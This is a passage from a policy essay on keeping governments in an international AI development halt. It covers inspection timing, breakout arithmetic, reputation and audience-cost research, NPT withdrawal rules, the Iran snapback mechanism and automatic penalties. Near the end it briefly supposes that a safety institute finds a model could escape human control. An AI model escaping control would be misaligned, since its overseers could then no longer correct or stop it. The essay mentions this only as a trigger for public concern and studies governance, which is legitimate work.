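The table compares a slow system, with monthly inspections and a three-month response, to a fast one, with weekly inspections and a two-week response. Forethought's figures imply the two-week breakout for an intelligence explosion in 2033, after years of adding chips.

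| Breakout time (B) | Slow system (I = 30 days, R = 90 days) | Fast system (I = 7 days, R = 14 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 245 days | 344 days |
| 4 months | None | 99 days |
| 6 weeks | The response comes 78 days too late | 21 days |
| 2 weeks | The response comes 106 days too late | The response comes 7 days too late |

Diplomacy has time to work even under the slow system if breakout takes a year, but only the fast system would be fast enough if it takes weeks, and no arms treaty has worked at that speed. Under New START, the United States needed almost six months after Russia's refusal just to make a formal finding. Short breakout times are also more likely soon after a halt begins, when a state may have a nearly finished model saved and ready to resume.

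A refusal could end the halt even if the state that made it was honest. Suppose the others had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that it was planning to break out. Suppose also that a state with such a plan would bar inspectors 80 per cent of the time, and a state without one 10 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the refusal raises their suspicion to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47 per cent

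In the payoff model used earlier, which uses invented numbers, a leading state that saw a 10 per cent risk of losing control in a race would leave the halt once it put the chance of a rival's breakout above 35 per cent. It could therefore leave even if it thought the rival was probably telling the truth.

Retaliating in kind wouldn't help much. The United States answered Russia by withholding its own data and visas, which left both countries knowing less about each other, a loss both could tolerate. Under an AI halt, the same response would leave each side guessing whether the other was training. Suspending the halt might well be lawful under Article 60, but it would restart the race. The law of countermeasures allows a response in another field, such as trade, which looks like the better option.

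### Could better drafting prevent this?

Drafters could forbid any party to suspend verification, whatever the other parties have done. This should be legally possible, because a treaty's own rules on breach take precedence over Article 60. A state that caught its rival cheating could still resume training, but it would have to keep admitting inspectors. The remaining parties would then know how far each side had got, and would have less reason to assume the worst. The victim would risk espionage, however, since it would be opening its laboratories to inspectors from a state that had just cheated. Using inspectors from third countries would reduce this risk but probably not remove it.

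A prohibition on refusing access can't force a state to grant it, but it can save the weeks that governments would otherwise spend arguing about whether the refusal is lawful.

A deadline would do more. The treaty could provide that a party is in material breach if inspectors have had no access to a registered site for, say, seven days, whatever the reason. Nobody would need to prove that forbidden training had occurred. With the fast system and a six-week breakout, seven days would leave a two-week margin. The treaty should also cap the total days without access, perhaps at ten in any 90, so that a state could not repeatedly shut inspectors out for six days and readmit them on the seventh.

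Even in six days, a cluster with 100,000 H100 chips could do about 20 times the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A stricter rule would require a site to power down as soon as inspectors lost access, and to stay off until they returned. Heat and electricity use are much easier to observe from outside than computation, so a site that was closed to inspectors and still running would be a visible breach from the first day. An honest government with a real security scare could comply, but its ordinary AI services would go down too. That might lead some governments to refuse the clause. The rule also does nothing about undeclared data centres.

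Any deadline also has to allow for earthquakes, broken sensors and inspectors' travel delays. If extensions were left to a council that works by consensus, as MIRI's Executive Council would, a state that barred inspectors could block a finding against it. It would be safer to treat a missed deadline as a breach unless members vote to excuse it, particularly if penalties are to follow automatically.

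## Would reputation or public opinion hold a government to a halt?

Reputation and public opinion would probably restrain a government only while it still needed other countries and its people still feared AI. Other governments might trust a state less after it left a halt, and so make fewer agreements with it. Voters might also turn against a leader who broke a public promise, which researchers call audience costs. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for a great power to comply if the other parties can't physically stop it from training.

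### How governments reacted to 222 exits

Schmidt provides the most direct evidence on reputation, having also studied how other governments reacted to the 222 first exits. For each exit, Schmidt counted how many treaties other states went on to join that the departing state already belonged to. For example, if Canada ratified four treaties in 1975 that the United States had already ratified, Canada scored four towards the United States for that year.

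Schmidt then used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing states that shared the abandoned treaty with states that had never joined it:

effect = (members' change after the exit) − (non-members' change after the exit)

Anything that made all countries join fewer treaties would affect both groups and cancel out. Schmidt also matched each member with non-members that resembled it in trade, power, democracy and how much they had cooperated with the departing state over the previous four years.

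Over the seven years starting with the exit, fellow members joined 7.9 per cent fewer of these treaties, relative to non-members. For a typical treaty with about 25 members, that means 339 ratifications instead of 368. The gap was 5.3 per cent after one year and reached 9.8 per cent after four. Members' cooperation was still below its old level ten years after the exit. It had not been falling before the exit, so the exit was probably not just a symptom of relations that had already worsened.

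Non-members' behaviour didn't change, although they could see the withdrawal too. A simple theory of reputation would predict that they would also become warier. Schmidt's explanation is that members are the ones who lose something. They remain bound by a promise the departing state has dropped, have to defend the treaty in public, and bear any material loss. When the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, Iran's president said the withdrawal had destroyed mutual trust. Japan, which was not a party, said only that it would be "discouraging" if the deal became hard to continue.

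Schmidt's main case study is France, which in 1966 left the NATO agreement governing allied forces on its soil. When President de Gaulle told the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that American troops must go, Rusk asked whether that included those buried in military cemeteries. The Soviet ambassador, by contrast, said his country would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. NATO members joined fewer agreements with France for several years, but cooperation had recovered by 1972, two years after de Gaulle's death. That recovery may be unusual, since a change of leader made little difference across Schmidt's whole sample.

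These results favor giving a halt as many members as possible. The reaction was stronger when a major power left, and when the treaty had at least 20 members. If only the United States, China and a few allies joined, most of the world would be non-members and might behave much as before.

Still, an 8 per cent fall in new treaties is a small loss compared with a chance at superintelligence. A government might even hope to gain from leaving, because Schmidt's later work finds that a withdrawal leads to more reforms of the treaty concerned, though it prevents a larger number in similar treaties. The main estimate also may not hold for an AI treaty, because few of the exits were from security treaties and the count gives a minor technical agreement the same weight as a military alliance. The data also mostly miss open breaches, which could provoke more anger than a lawful exit.

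### Does a state have one reputation or several?

A state can be reliable about trade and unreliable about arms, and its partners should take that difference into account. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, compare this to hiring a teenager to build a website. If he does it badly, you might not trust him with your house keys either if you hardly know him, but if you have known him since he was a child, you would conclude only that he can't program.

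Downs and Jones argue that a broken agreement should lower trust in another agreement only if the same pressures affect the burden of keeping both. The state must also value the other agreement no more than the one it broke, because a small rise in the burden is enough to make it abandon an agreement from which it gains little. If it abandons one from which it gains a lot, the promises it values less are in doubt too.

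If the United States left an AI halt because the forbidden models had become very valuable, other governments would have good reason to doubt its promises about AI and chips, but hardly any reason to doubt that it would keep its fishing treaties. The damage to its reputation could spread further, though, because advanced AI might give states more reason to break many other promises. A state that expected AI to give it far better weapons, for instance, might regret its arms control treaties.

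Schmidt's data partly contradict the idea that a state has separate reputations for different subjects. After a state left a security or economic treaty, its fellow members also joined fewer human rights and environmental treaties with it, though this effect was weaker once Schmidt excluded treaties that belonged to both groups. Downs and Jones also distinguish reputation, which is what everybody believes about a state's reliability, from retaliation by the states it has wronged. Only fellow members reacted in Schmidt's study, so much of the effect may be resentment or retaliation.

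The legal scholar Rachel Brewster adds that reputation restrains a state less if its past conduct is a poor guide to its future conduct. A government may face the choice between a treaty and superintelligence only once, so other states could infer rather little from its decision about how it would behave over tariffs.

A law review article, *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, argues that a state that violates a security agreement risks more than exclusion from later treaties, because other states may come to see it as a threat. That seems likely for AI. A country that left a halt to build superintelligence would look as if it meant to dominate everyone else, and its neighbours could arm or form alliances against it whether or not it kept its other promises.

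### What if leaving ends the need for partners?

Reputation can restrain a state only if it expects to want cooperation later. Let g be the immediate gain from leaving, c the yearly value of the cooperation that leaving would destroy, and d the weight the government puts on next year compared with this one. If the losses start next year and continue indefinitely, they are worth

cd + cd² + cd³ + … = cd/(1 − d)

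and the state stays if g is smaller than that.

With invented values of g = 10, c = 1 and d = 0.95, the lost cooperation is worth 19, which is more than g, so the state stays. Now suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the AI the state builds after leaving would let it make or take whatever it now gets from its partners. It would then miss their cooperation in only 40 per cent of cases, so the expected loss falls to 0.4 × 19 = 7.6. This is less than g, so the state leaves.

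| Assumption | Value of the cooperation lost | With a gain of 10, the state |
|---|---|---|
| Partners stop cooperating for good | 19 | Stays |
| As above, with a 60% chance that leaving ends the need for partners | 7.6 | Leaves |
| As above, but instead with a 5% chance each year that a rival's breakthrough ends the cooperation anyway | 9.3 | Leaves |
| Partners cut their cooperation by 8%, about the fall that Schmidt found in new treaties | 1.5 | Leaves |

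The 5 per cent row describes a state that fears a rival more than it hopes to win. If the cooperation may not last, the state loses less by leaving, and with these numbers a yearly risk of just over 4 per cent that it will end is enough to make leaving the better choice. The last row is closest to the evidence. Its assumption that the value of cooperation falls in proportion to the number of new treaties is crude, and a very alarming exit would surely provoke a bigger reaction. But partners would have to withdraw more than half of their cooperation to outweigh a gain of 10, and Schmidt found nothing near that.

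Finke's assumption about reputation therefore depends on what governments think AI will do. Finke writes that reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI would still gain from trading with states without it, and calls it uncertain whether they would. If officials expect AI to raise economic growth by a few points a year, they will still want export markets, allies and foreign suppliers, and concern for reputation could do a fair amount to hold them to the halt. If they expect the winner of a race to become self-sufficient within a year or two, it could do very little. Even then, the winner would need partners until it had won. American AI companies, for example, rely on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. So a state might worry about its reputation at the start of a race but not near the end.

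### Would voters punish a leader who left?

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a contest in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. The longer the public confrontation lasts, the more a leader suffers at home for backing down, so a leader who keeps escalating shows that the threat is serious. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than dictatorships, because their leaders have more to fear from the public. By the same logic, a president who had told voters that a halt was vital would find it hard to abandon the halt, and other governments could rely more on the president's commitment.

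Michael Tomz tested whether the public punishes leaders in this way. In an experiment published in 2007, Americans read about a country invading its neighbour. Approval was 16 percentage points lower for a president who threatened to intervene and then did nothing than for one who stayed out from the start. When asked why they disapproved, 72 per cent said the president had said one thing and done another.

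A government that left a halt would be breaking a promise to hold back, which is different from failing to carry out a threat. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) tested reactions to both among 2,226 Americans recruited online. Respondents read about a similar invasion and said whether they approved of how the president had handled it.

| What the president said | What the president did | Approval |
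|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| The US will send troops | Stayed out | 29% |
| The US will send troops | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |
| The US will send troops | Sent troops | 53% |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |

Breaking the promise of restraint lowered approval by 12 points, compared with 22 points for the empty threat. When the president cited new information that intervening would serve American interests and that military experts agreed, the 12-point penalty shrank to about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In an earlier study, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that 39 per cent approved of a president who backed down from a threat while citing new information, compared with 33 per cent for one who had never made the threat. That difference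 was not statistically significant either, but the excuse had spared the president a loss of approval.

This makes a conditional halt harder to sustain, because a leader who wanted to leave would almost always have something new to cite, such as intelligence about a secret Chinese project or a company's claim to have solved the safety problem that triggered the halt. Classified intelligence would be particularly convenient because voters couldn't check it.

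The penalty for leaving a halt could also be larger than 12 points. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may have understood "will stay out" to mean "for now". A treaty would set out exactly when the duty to halt applied and what it required, so breaking it would be harder to explain away. But the penalty could also be smaller, because the respondents had no party loyalty to the imaginary president, and loyalty would protect a real one. A president would most fear the anger of their own supporters, but Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, finds that announcing a withdrawal mainly influences those supporters and makes them less keen on the agreement.

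In an experiment published in 2014, Stephen Chaudoin asked Americans about a president's trade policy and told some of them that it would break an international agreement. This information mattered mainly to people who had no firm opinion on the policy, while those with strong views on trade hardly reacted to it. An AI treaty might therefore sway undecided voters, but it would do little to change the minds of people who were sure that America must win the AI race or who already wanted AI stopped.

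Criticism from abroad could add to the pressure. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz found that when foreign countries shamed the United States over the Paris climate agreement, Americans became more supportive of complying. Shaming worked better against a country that had partly complied than against one that had done nothing, so it might be more useful for improving partial compliance with a halt than for preventing outright withdrawal.

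### Audience costs in real crises

Historians and political scientists have had trouble finding audience costs outside experiments. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for them in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders rarely made threats clear enough to commit themselves to acting. When they wanted to back down, they could say that the rival had not done what they had warned against, or that they had already responded in some milder way. A government would be making much the same excuse if it denied that the trigger for an AI halt had been met.

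Snyder and Borghard also found that the public cared more about the policy than about the leader's consistency. They found no case in which a public that wanted peace punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. The public punished leaders only in a few cases where it had been hawkish all along, and in those cases it was hard to tell whether people were angry that the leader had broken his word or that he had backed down.

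Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying great-power crises that ended without war. He argued that democratic leaders avoid commitments that limit their options, and that their opponents take little notice when they do make them. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, replied that these claims are hard to reconcile, because leaders would have no reason to avoid commitments they could break without consequence. Slantchev also used some of Trachtenberg's own cases as evidence against him. In 1911 the German foreign minister stirred up national feeling over Morocco, and his government then suffered serious political damage at home for accepting what the public saw as a humiliation.

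Slantchev's reply supports the idea that audience costs exist, but not that they would bind a government to a halt. If leaders fear being trapped, they will try to negotiate a vague trigger. But a treaty with a numerical compute limit is much more definite than most threats made in a crisis, so the excuses would be harder to use once a state had signed one.

Leaders also have to consider how much support they could lose by keeping their word. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) makes this point about presidents who threaten war. A president who stayed in a halt might have to explain falling share prices and, far worse, reports that China was still training AI models. If staying would lose more votes than leaving, a 12-point penalty for leaving wouldn't keep a president in the halt.

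### Would Chinese leaders face any of this?

Voters can't remove China's leaders, but other members of the elite might. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that autocrats face audience costs if the elites around them have reason to punish a broken commitment and can act together, and if foreigners can see that the leader is at risk. Weeks studied past military disputes and found that democracies were no better at generating these costs than most autocracies. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) estimates these costs country by country and finds that they depend on press freedom, the rules for removing leaders and rivalries between states, not just on whether a country is a democracy.

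Weeks's conditions probably fit China less well now than in 2008. Xi Jinping has abolished the limit on presidential terms and removed many potential rivals, and outsiders can see very little of what happens among the party's leaders. The US government would therefore have trouble telling whether leaving a halt would hurt Xi politically. Chinese nationalists might also be angrier about a halt that preserved an American lead than about a broken promise.

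### What polls on AI leave out

Many people say they want AI development slowed or stopped. In 2023, Jamie Elsey and David Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities found that 51 per cent of Americans would support a pause on some AI research and 25 per cent would oppose it. In a YouGov poll that *Time* reported in early 2025, 60 per cent of Britons favoured a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, reported in October 2025 that 64 per cent of Americans thought superhuman AI should be built only after it was proved safe, or not at all. Finke takes such polls as a sign that public support is plausible in the United States and Britain, but notes that data are sparse for most other countries.

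These polls are all at least a year old, and more importantly, they measure whether people like the idea of a pause, not whether they would vote against a leader who ended one. Respondents weren't told what the halt had done to their jobs or pensions, or that a rival might be cheating. Nor did the polls compare a government that broke a treaty with one that had never signed. An experiment like Levy and colleagues' could make that comparison by describing a president who restarts AI training, and varying whether a treaty forbids it, whether the president cites new intelligence, and whether China has already started. The audience cost would be how much more people disapproved of the president when a treaty forbade the restart.

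The best reason to expect public opinion to help is that voters might fear AI itself. If a safety institute had just found that a model could escape human control, and most people believed it, restarting that model's training would seem reckless. Voters would punish a leader for it with or without a treaty, which fits Snyder and Borghard's finding that they care more about the policy itself than about a leader's consistency. The treaty would still make the restart more visible, because a formal notice of withdrawal is hard to hide and gives opponents something to rally against.

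But the same finding means that public opinion could turn against the treaty. People who believed that China was about to win might demand that their own government leave, and care little that it had signed. Public opinion will hold a government to the halt only if people fear the technology more than the rival, and a government that wants to leave will have every reason to stress the threat from the rival.

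Voters also need time to act. They can't punish a secret breach until somebody exposes it. If a state could go from restarting training to superintelligence in six weeks, the next election would come too late to affect the decision, and an American president in a second term can't run again. Protests, resignations at the AI companies and pressure from Congress could come before an election, especially during a long notice period.

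## Can the consequences of leaving be made automatic?

Governments can agree on penalties before anyone leaves a treaty, so that they don't have to win a vote during a crisis. The Security Council took almost four years to penalise North Korea, and other states have since tried to make the next response faster. But someone still has to carry out each penalty, and penalties that would work against the United States or China are hard to design.

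### Proposals for the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections when North Korea left the NPT, has spent years trying to close a gap in the treaty. The standard inspection agreement lasts only while a state remains a party, and Goldschmidt (2015) points out that it doesn't cover what happens after a withdrawal. A member could therefore buy reactors and fuel under inspection, give three months' notice, and then keep them without inspectors unless the seller had arranged otherwise.

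The European Union's *Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005) proposed that the notice period start only when a state sent written notice to every party and to the Security Council, and that no other declaration could shorten it. This would rule out an exit on one day's notice like the one North Korea claimed. The Council would treat any notice as urgent, examine the state's reasons for leaving and consider a special inspection. A departing state would remain liable for earlier violations. It would also have to stop using nuclear equipment acquired from abroad, which would be frozen and then dismantled or returned under IAEA control.

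Other governments had similar ideas. According to Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, France argued that a violator shouldn't escape responsibility by leaving, and Germany wanted everything a state had obtained as a member restricted to peaceful use. In 2008 the United States and South Korea asked all states to end nuclear cooperation with any country that left.

Most of these papers propose guaranteeing a quick meeting but leaving the penalty to be decided there. Goldschmidt (2008), in *Saving the NPT and the Nonproliferation Regime*, went further and asked the Council to adopt in advance two binding resolutions that name no country.

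The first would apply to any state that the IAEA found in breach of its inspection agreement, whether or not it left. The Council would order the state to give inspectors wider access, and the IAEA would report within 60 days. If the state hadn't fully cooperated, the Council would order it to suspend uranium enrichment and plutonium extraction. If it still refused, all countries would have to stop supplying it with military equipment.

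Under the second resolution, leaving the NPT after such a finding would count as a threat to international peace, a determination the Council needs before it can use its binding powers. Nuclear material and equipment the state had received as a member would be frozen at once and removed as soon as possible.

The first resolution is not fully automatic because the Council would have to vote at each step. In Goldschmidt's draft, the Council "shall forthwith adopt a specific resolution" each time, so a permanent member could support the general rule and then veto its use against a friendly state. The second resolution is stronger because the freeze is part of the standing resolution and needs no later vote.

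Goldschmidt also wanted exporters to insist on inspections that continue after withdrawal. An older type of IAEA agreement covers particular facilities and materials and doesn't depend on NPT membership. It could stay inactive while the buyer was a member and take effect if the buyer left. This is a survival clause, which keeps some obligations in force after withdrawal. It needs no Security Council vote, but it covers only what exporters supply, so it would not have covered North Korea's main reactor, which the country built itself.

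### What the Security Council adopted in 2009

The UN Security Council (2009) took up several of these ideas in Resolution 1887, in much weaker forms.

| Proposal | What the Council adopted | What it left to discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Fast response to a notice of withdrawal | It will address any notice "without delay", including the stated reasons | The deadline, and whether to do anything |
| Responsibility for earlier violations | It affirms that a state remains responsible after leaving | Who decides what the state owes |
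| Return of supplied equipment | It "encourages" exporters to reserve a right to demand equipment back | Whether exporters write this into contracts, and whether they use it |
| Continued inspection | It "urges" exporters to make this a condition of sale | Whether exporters do so |

The right of return would also cover plutonium that a buyer had made in a supplied reactor. Exporters could exercise this right if the IAEA's board found the buyer in breach, even if the buyer hadn't withdrawn. The White House said the resolution contained new provisions to deter withdrawal. That seems to overstate how new they were, since general treaty law already held states responsible for their earlier violations and exporters were already free to set conditions. Ford describes the resolution as non-binding and as the only action anyone had taken on these proposals.

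### Why the stronger versions failed

The NPT gives each party the right to leave, and many governments thought the stronger proposals would change that right. Ford, a former American official who supports tougher penalties, accepts that there is something unfair about changing the terms after states have ratified. Supporters tried to meet this objection by limiting the penalties to states already caught in a violation, but Ford reports that this didn't satisfy the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries.

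These countries also distrust the nuclear powers. The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate disarmament, and bars its other members from having them. Many non-nuclear states think that making withdrawal harder would hold them to their side of the bargain while the five neglected theirs. Goldschmidt predicted in 2008 that these states would keep opposing his measures until there was more convincing progress on disarmament.

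A few governments may want to keep the option of leaving, and Ford names Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Ford concedes that an exit could be justified, for example if a democracy had lost its allies and faced invasion by a nuclear power. A penalty that applied to every exit would punish that democracy too.

Finally, a binding resolution needs the consent of all five permanent members of the Council. In 1993 China refused to support steps to restrain North Korea, although the other four seemed ready to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*. Ford thinks Russia and China tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies. Both governments would surely dispute that, and they voted for sanctions on North Korea in 2006. But it is fairly clear that they prefer to decide case by case, which an automatic rule would prevent.

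The NPT's members had another chance to adopt measures on withdrawal at the 2026 review conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May. The United Nations had listed such measures among the conference's subjects. The conference's president put forward four versions of a final document, but the members agreed on none of them, as the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* records, so they adopted nothing on withdrawal.

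The 2026 NPT review conference failed because of disputes about Iran, not about exit rules. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Since these conferences work by consensus, a country thinking of leaving can block any new rule about leaving.

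An AI halt would avoid the first of these problems, because its drafters could write the penalties into the original treaty. No party could then complain that the terms had changed later.

### How snapback reversed the veto

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained the best-known automatic penalty in arms control. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted the sanctions it had imposed between 2006 and 2010. Under Resolution 2231, which all 15 Council members supported, those sanctions would return unless the Council decided to keep them lifted. This is called snapback, and it worked as follows:

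1. A party that thought another was breaking the deal complained to a joint commission, which had 15 days to settle the matter.
2. Foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board then had another 15 days, and the commission had five more to consider the board's opinion.
3. If the complaining party was still dissatisfied, it could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
4. The Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
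5. If no such resolution passed, the old sanctions came back.

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto, so an accused state can normally escape sanctions if one ally has a veto. Under snapback, sanctions on Iran would return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A single hostile veto was therefore enough to restore them, and Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to prevent it. But snapback could restore only penalties that the Council had already agreed on.

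### What happened when states used it

The United States was the first to try to use snapback, in August 2020. President Trump had left the deal in 2018, but his administration argued that the United States could still use snapback because Resolution 2231 listed the country as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and the Council did not act on the American notice.

Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, above the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent. The three governments offered to delay the snapback if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with Washington. They also faced a deadline, since the snapback power would expire on 18 October.

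On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes, so it failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay their return by six months also received four votes. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

Russia and China refused to recognise the UN sanctions. They argued that the three European governments had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and had broken their own promises under it, so their notice was void. In October both countries joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired. The European Union restored its own sanctions, while China went on buying Iranian oil, which the UN sanctions didn't ban.

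Snapback settled in advance how the Council would decide, but governments then disputed whether anyone had validly triggered it. In 2020 that dispute kept the mechanism from taking effect at all, and in 2025 it led two permanent members to openly ignore the result.

### Did the penalty deter Iran or provoke it?

Snapback probably did little to deter Iran after 2018. Iran broke the enrichment limits step by step from 2019 despite the threat of snapback, most likely because the United States had already reimposed its own much heavier sanctions. A penalty deters a state only if it would leave the state noticeably worse off, and Iran was by then suffering most of the damage whatever it did. Iran had kept to the limits until a year after the American exit, which is consistent with deterrence, but Iran may also have complied because it was getting what it had bargained for.

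There is more evidence of provocation, though not of the worst kind. In January 2020 Iran's foreign minister threatened that Iran would leave the NPT if European governments sent its case to the Security Council (introduction to Goldschmidt 2020, *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal*). When they finally did so and the sanctions returned, Iran stayed in the NPT but abandoned an inspection agreement it had made with the IAEA less than three weeks earlier.

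Iran has talked more about leaving the NPT since then, but it is hard to attribute that to snapback. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, two months before the European notice, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA soon afterwards. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026. A memorandum signed in June was meant to end the war, but 60 days of planned negotiations ended in August without a clear result, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in September that Iran had not decided whether to leave and that it would depend on what the United States did.

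AGSI's *Is Iran Planning to Withdraw From the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* quotes Rezaei complaining that NPT membership does nothing to prevent an American attack. It also describes a new book by a former Iranian ambassador, in which the man who was foreign minister in 2019 recalls proposing that Iran suspend its NPT commitments and negotiate directly with Trump. Iranian leaders were therefore discussing something close to withdrawal six years before snapback.

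Парламентская газета's *Fars* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said parliament was ready to pass an exit law quickly once the leadership decided to leave. The leadership had not decided to, and one reason may be that Russia and China don't support an exit, as Izvestia reported in September. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, an Iranian legislator, gave another explanation, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate. He said that senior officials had given instructions not to leave, that merely announcing an exit could do Iran additional harm, and that Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon.

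If a penalty applies only when a state formally announces its withdrawal, a government can avoid it by staying in the treaty and building the weapon first. Penalties for leaving an AI halt should therefore depend on what a state does, such as restarting training or shutting out inspectors, and not just on whether it has announced its withdrawal.

### Penalties against a state with a veto

The Security Council could adopt a snapback for an AI halt. When the treaty took effect, the Council would pass sanctions against any party that broke the halt, suspend them, and provide that they return unless it voted otherwise. Neither the United States nor China could then veto the sanctions after a breach.

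Each great power would have to vote in advance for sanctions on itself. Russia and China accepted snapback, the automatic return of UN sanctions, in 2015 when the target was Iran, and they still rejected its use ten years later. A great power facing sanctions itself would have far more reason to call the trigger invalid, and other governments would have to choose between accepting that claim and losing their largest trading partner. The sanctions could also come too late. The full procedure for Iran could take 65 days, so if a state needed six weeks to break out, it would finish more than three weeks before the sanctions took effect.

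Members can carry out other penalties without the Council.

| Consequence | Who has to act | What a departing US or China could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| New UN sanctions | Security Council | Veto them |
| Snapback of UN sanctions | One complaining party, then every government that enforces them | Refuse to approve the mechanism at the start, or deny later that it was validly used |
| Sanctions under members' own laws | Each member | Retaliate, or bargain for exemptions |
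| Return of supplied chips or machines | The exporter | Keep them |
| Continued inspection | Inspectors and the departing state | Bar the inspectors |
| Release of the other parties from the halt | Nobody, if the treaty provides for it | Nothing |

Ford recommends the third of these for the NPT. Like-minded countries would pass laws imposing mandatory sanctions on any state that withdraws after violating the treaty. The IAEA, the Security Council or the sanctioning country's own authorities could make the finding of a violation, so no foreign veto could block it.

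A 1994 American law required the president to sanction any additional country that tested a nuclear weapon, and gave him no power to waive the sanctions. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions. Two months later Congress exempted credit for food exports, as American farmers wanted to sell wheat to Pakistan. In October it let the president waive most of the rest for a year. President Bush removed what remained in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. The law made the sanctions start promptly, but it neither prevented the tests nor kept the sanctions in place once they hurt American interests. A government sanctioning the United States or China would face pressure to lift the sanctions much sooner.

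The exporter's right of return would not transfer well to AI. A nuclear exporter can claim plutonium that the buyer has made with the exporter's equipment. The AI equivalent would be a claim on any model trained with the supplied chips, but the buyer could hand over one copy of the model and keep another. The buyer would also have little reason to return the chips, which is the same weakness as in MIRI's surrender rule. Cutting off new supplies or disabling the chips remotely would not depend on the buyer's cooperation.

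### When the finding is wrong

An automatic penalty also removes the chance to notice a mistake. Suppose inspectors check 20 data centres once a month, which makes 1,200 checks in five years. Each check wrongly indicates forbidden training one time in a thousand and detects actual forbidden training 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that one check in 10,000 takes place while a state is cheating. The table compares a penalty that follows a single alarm with one that requires a second, independent test to confirm the alarm.

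| | One alarm is enough | Two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false penalty in five years | 70% | 0.1% |
| Chance of catching real training at a given check | 90% | 81% |
| Chance that a penalty is deserved | 8% | 99% |

These numbers are invented, but most alarms from even a very accurate test are false if cheating is rare. The second test helps a lot only if its errors are unrelated to the first test's. Two teams using the same flawed method could easily make the same mistake. A second test also takes time, which the members may not have, and a state could use the delay to finish its training run.

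Everyone can see when a state has given notice of withdrawal or missed a fixed deadline for letting inspectors back in, so these events are much easier to establish than forbidden training. Penalties could follow them automatically unless members voted to excuse the delay. A disputed finding about what a data centre has been computing needs some human judgement. For these cases, the treaty's own council could borrow from snapback. A penalty would begin after, say, ten days unless a large majority voted to stop it, and the accused state would have no vote. Ideally, members could easily reverse the first penalties, such as suspending the state's access to shared technical data.

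Releasing the other parties from the halt, as the Washington Naval Treaty did when Japan left, is the most certain consequence because nobody has to enforce it. But it is also the most dangerous one to make automatic. A mistaken sanction costs money and can be lifted, whereas a mistaken release could restart the race within days and give the accused state strong reason to join in. The parties should have to vote before any release, even if voting takes some time.

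## Could deposits, trade cut-offs or temporary exemptions keep states in?

Deposits, trade cut-offs and similar tools could probably keep most countries in an AI halt, but they are weakest against the United States and China. Governments and economists designed these tools for problems such as tariffs and the ozone layer, where a state that breaks its promise makes limited gains. A state that leaves an AI halt may hope to gain far more.

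### Paying a deposit in advance

Governments usually have to impose sanctions after a state has broken its promise, when it can resist them. Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, propose that each country instead pay a deposit to a neutral institution in advance. If all of them pay, each decides whether to do its share, and the institution returns the deposit only to those that do. If any country fails to pay, the institution refunds the others and no country is committed.

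Let c be the amount a country has promised to contribute, a what each unit costs it, and b the benefit it gets itself from each unit. By holding back, it saves ac and loses bc, so the deposit d must satisfy

d > (a − b)c

Suppose ten countries each promise to spend $100 billion on a shared problem, and every dollar spent is worth 30 cents to each of them. If all ten keep the promise, each gets $300 billion of benefits for its $100 billion. But a country that holds back saves $100 billion and loses only $30 billion in benefits, so it gains $70 billion. If holding back would also forfeit a deposit of more than $70 billion, the country does better to contribute, no matter what the others do.

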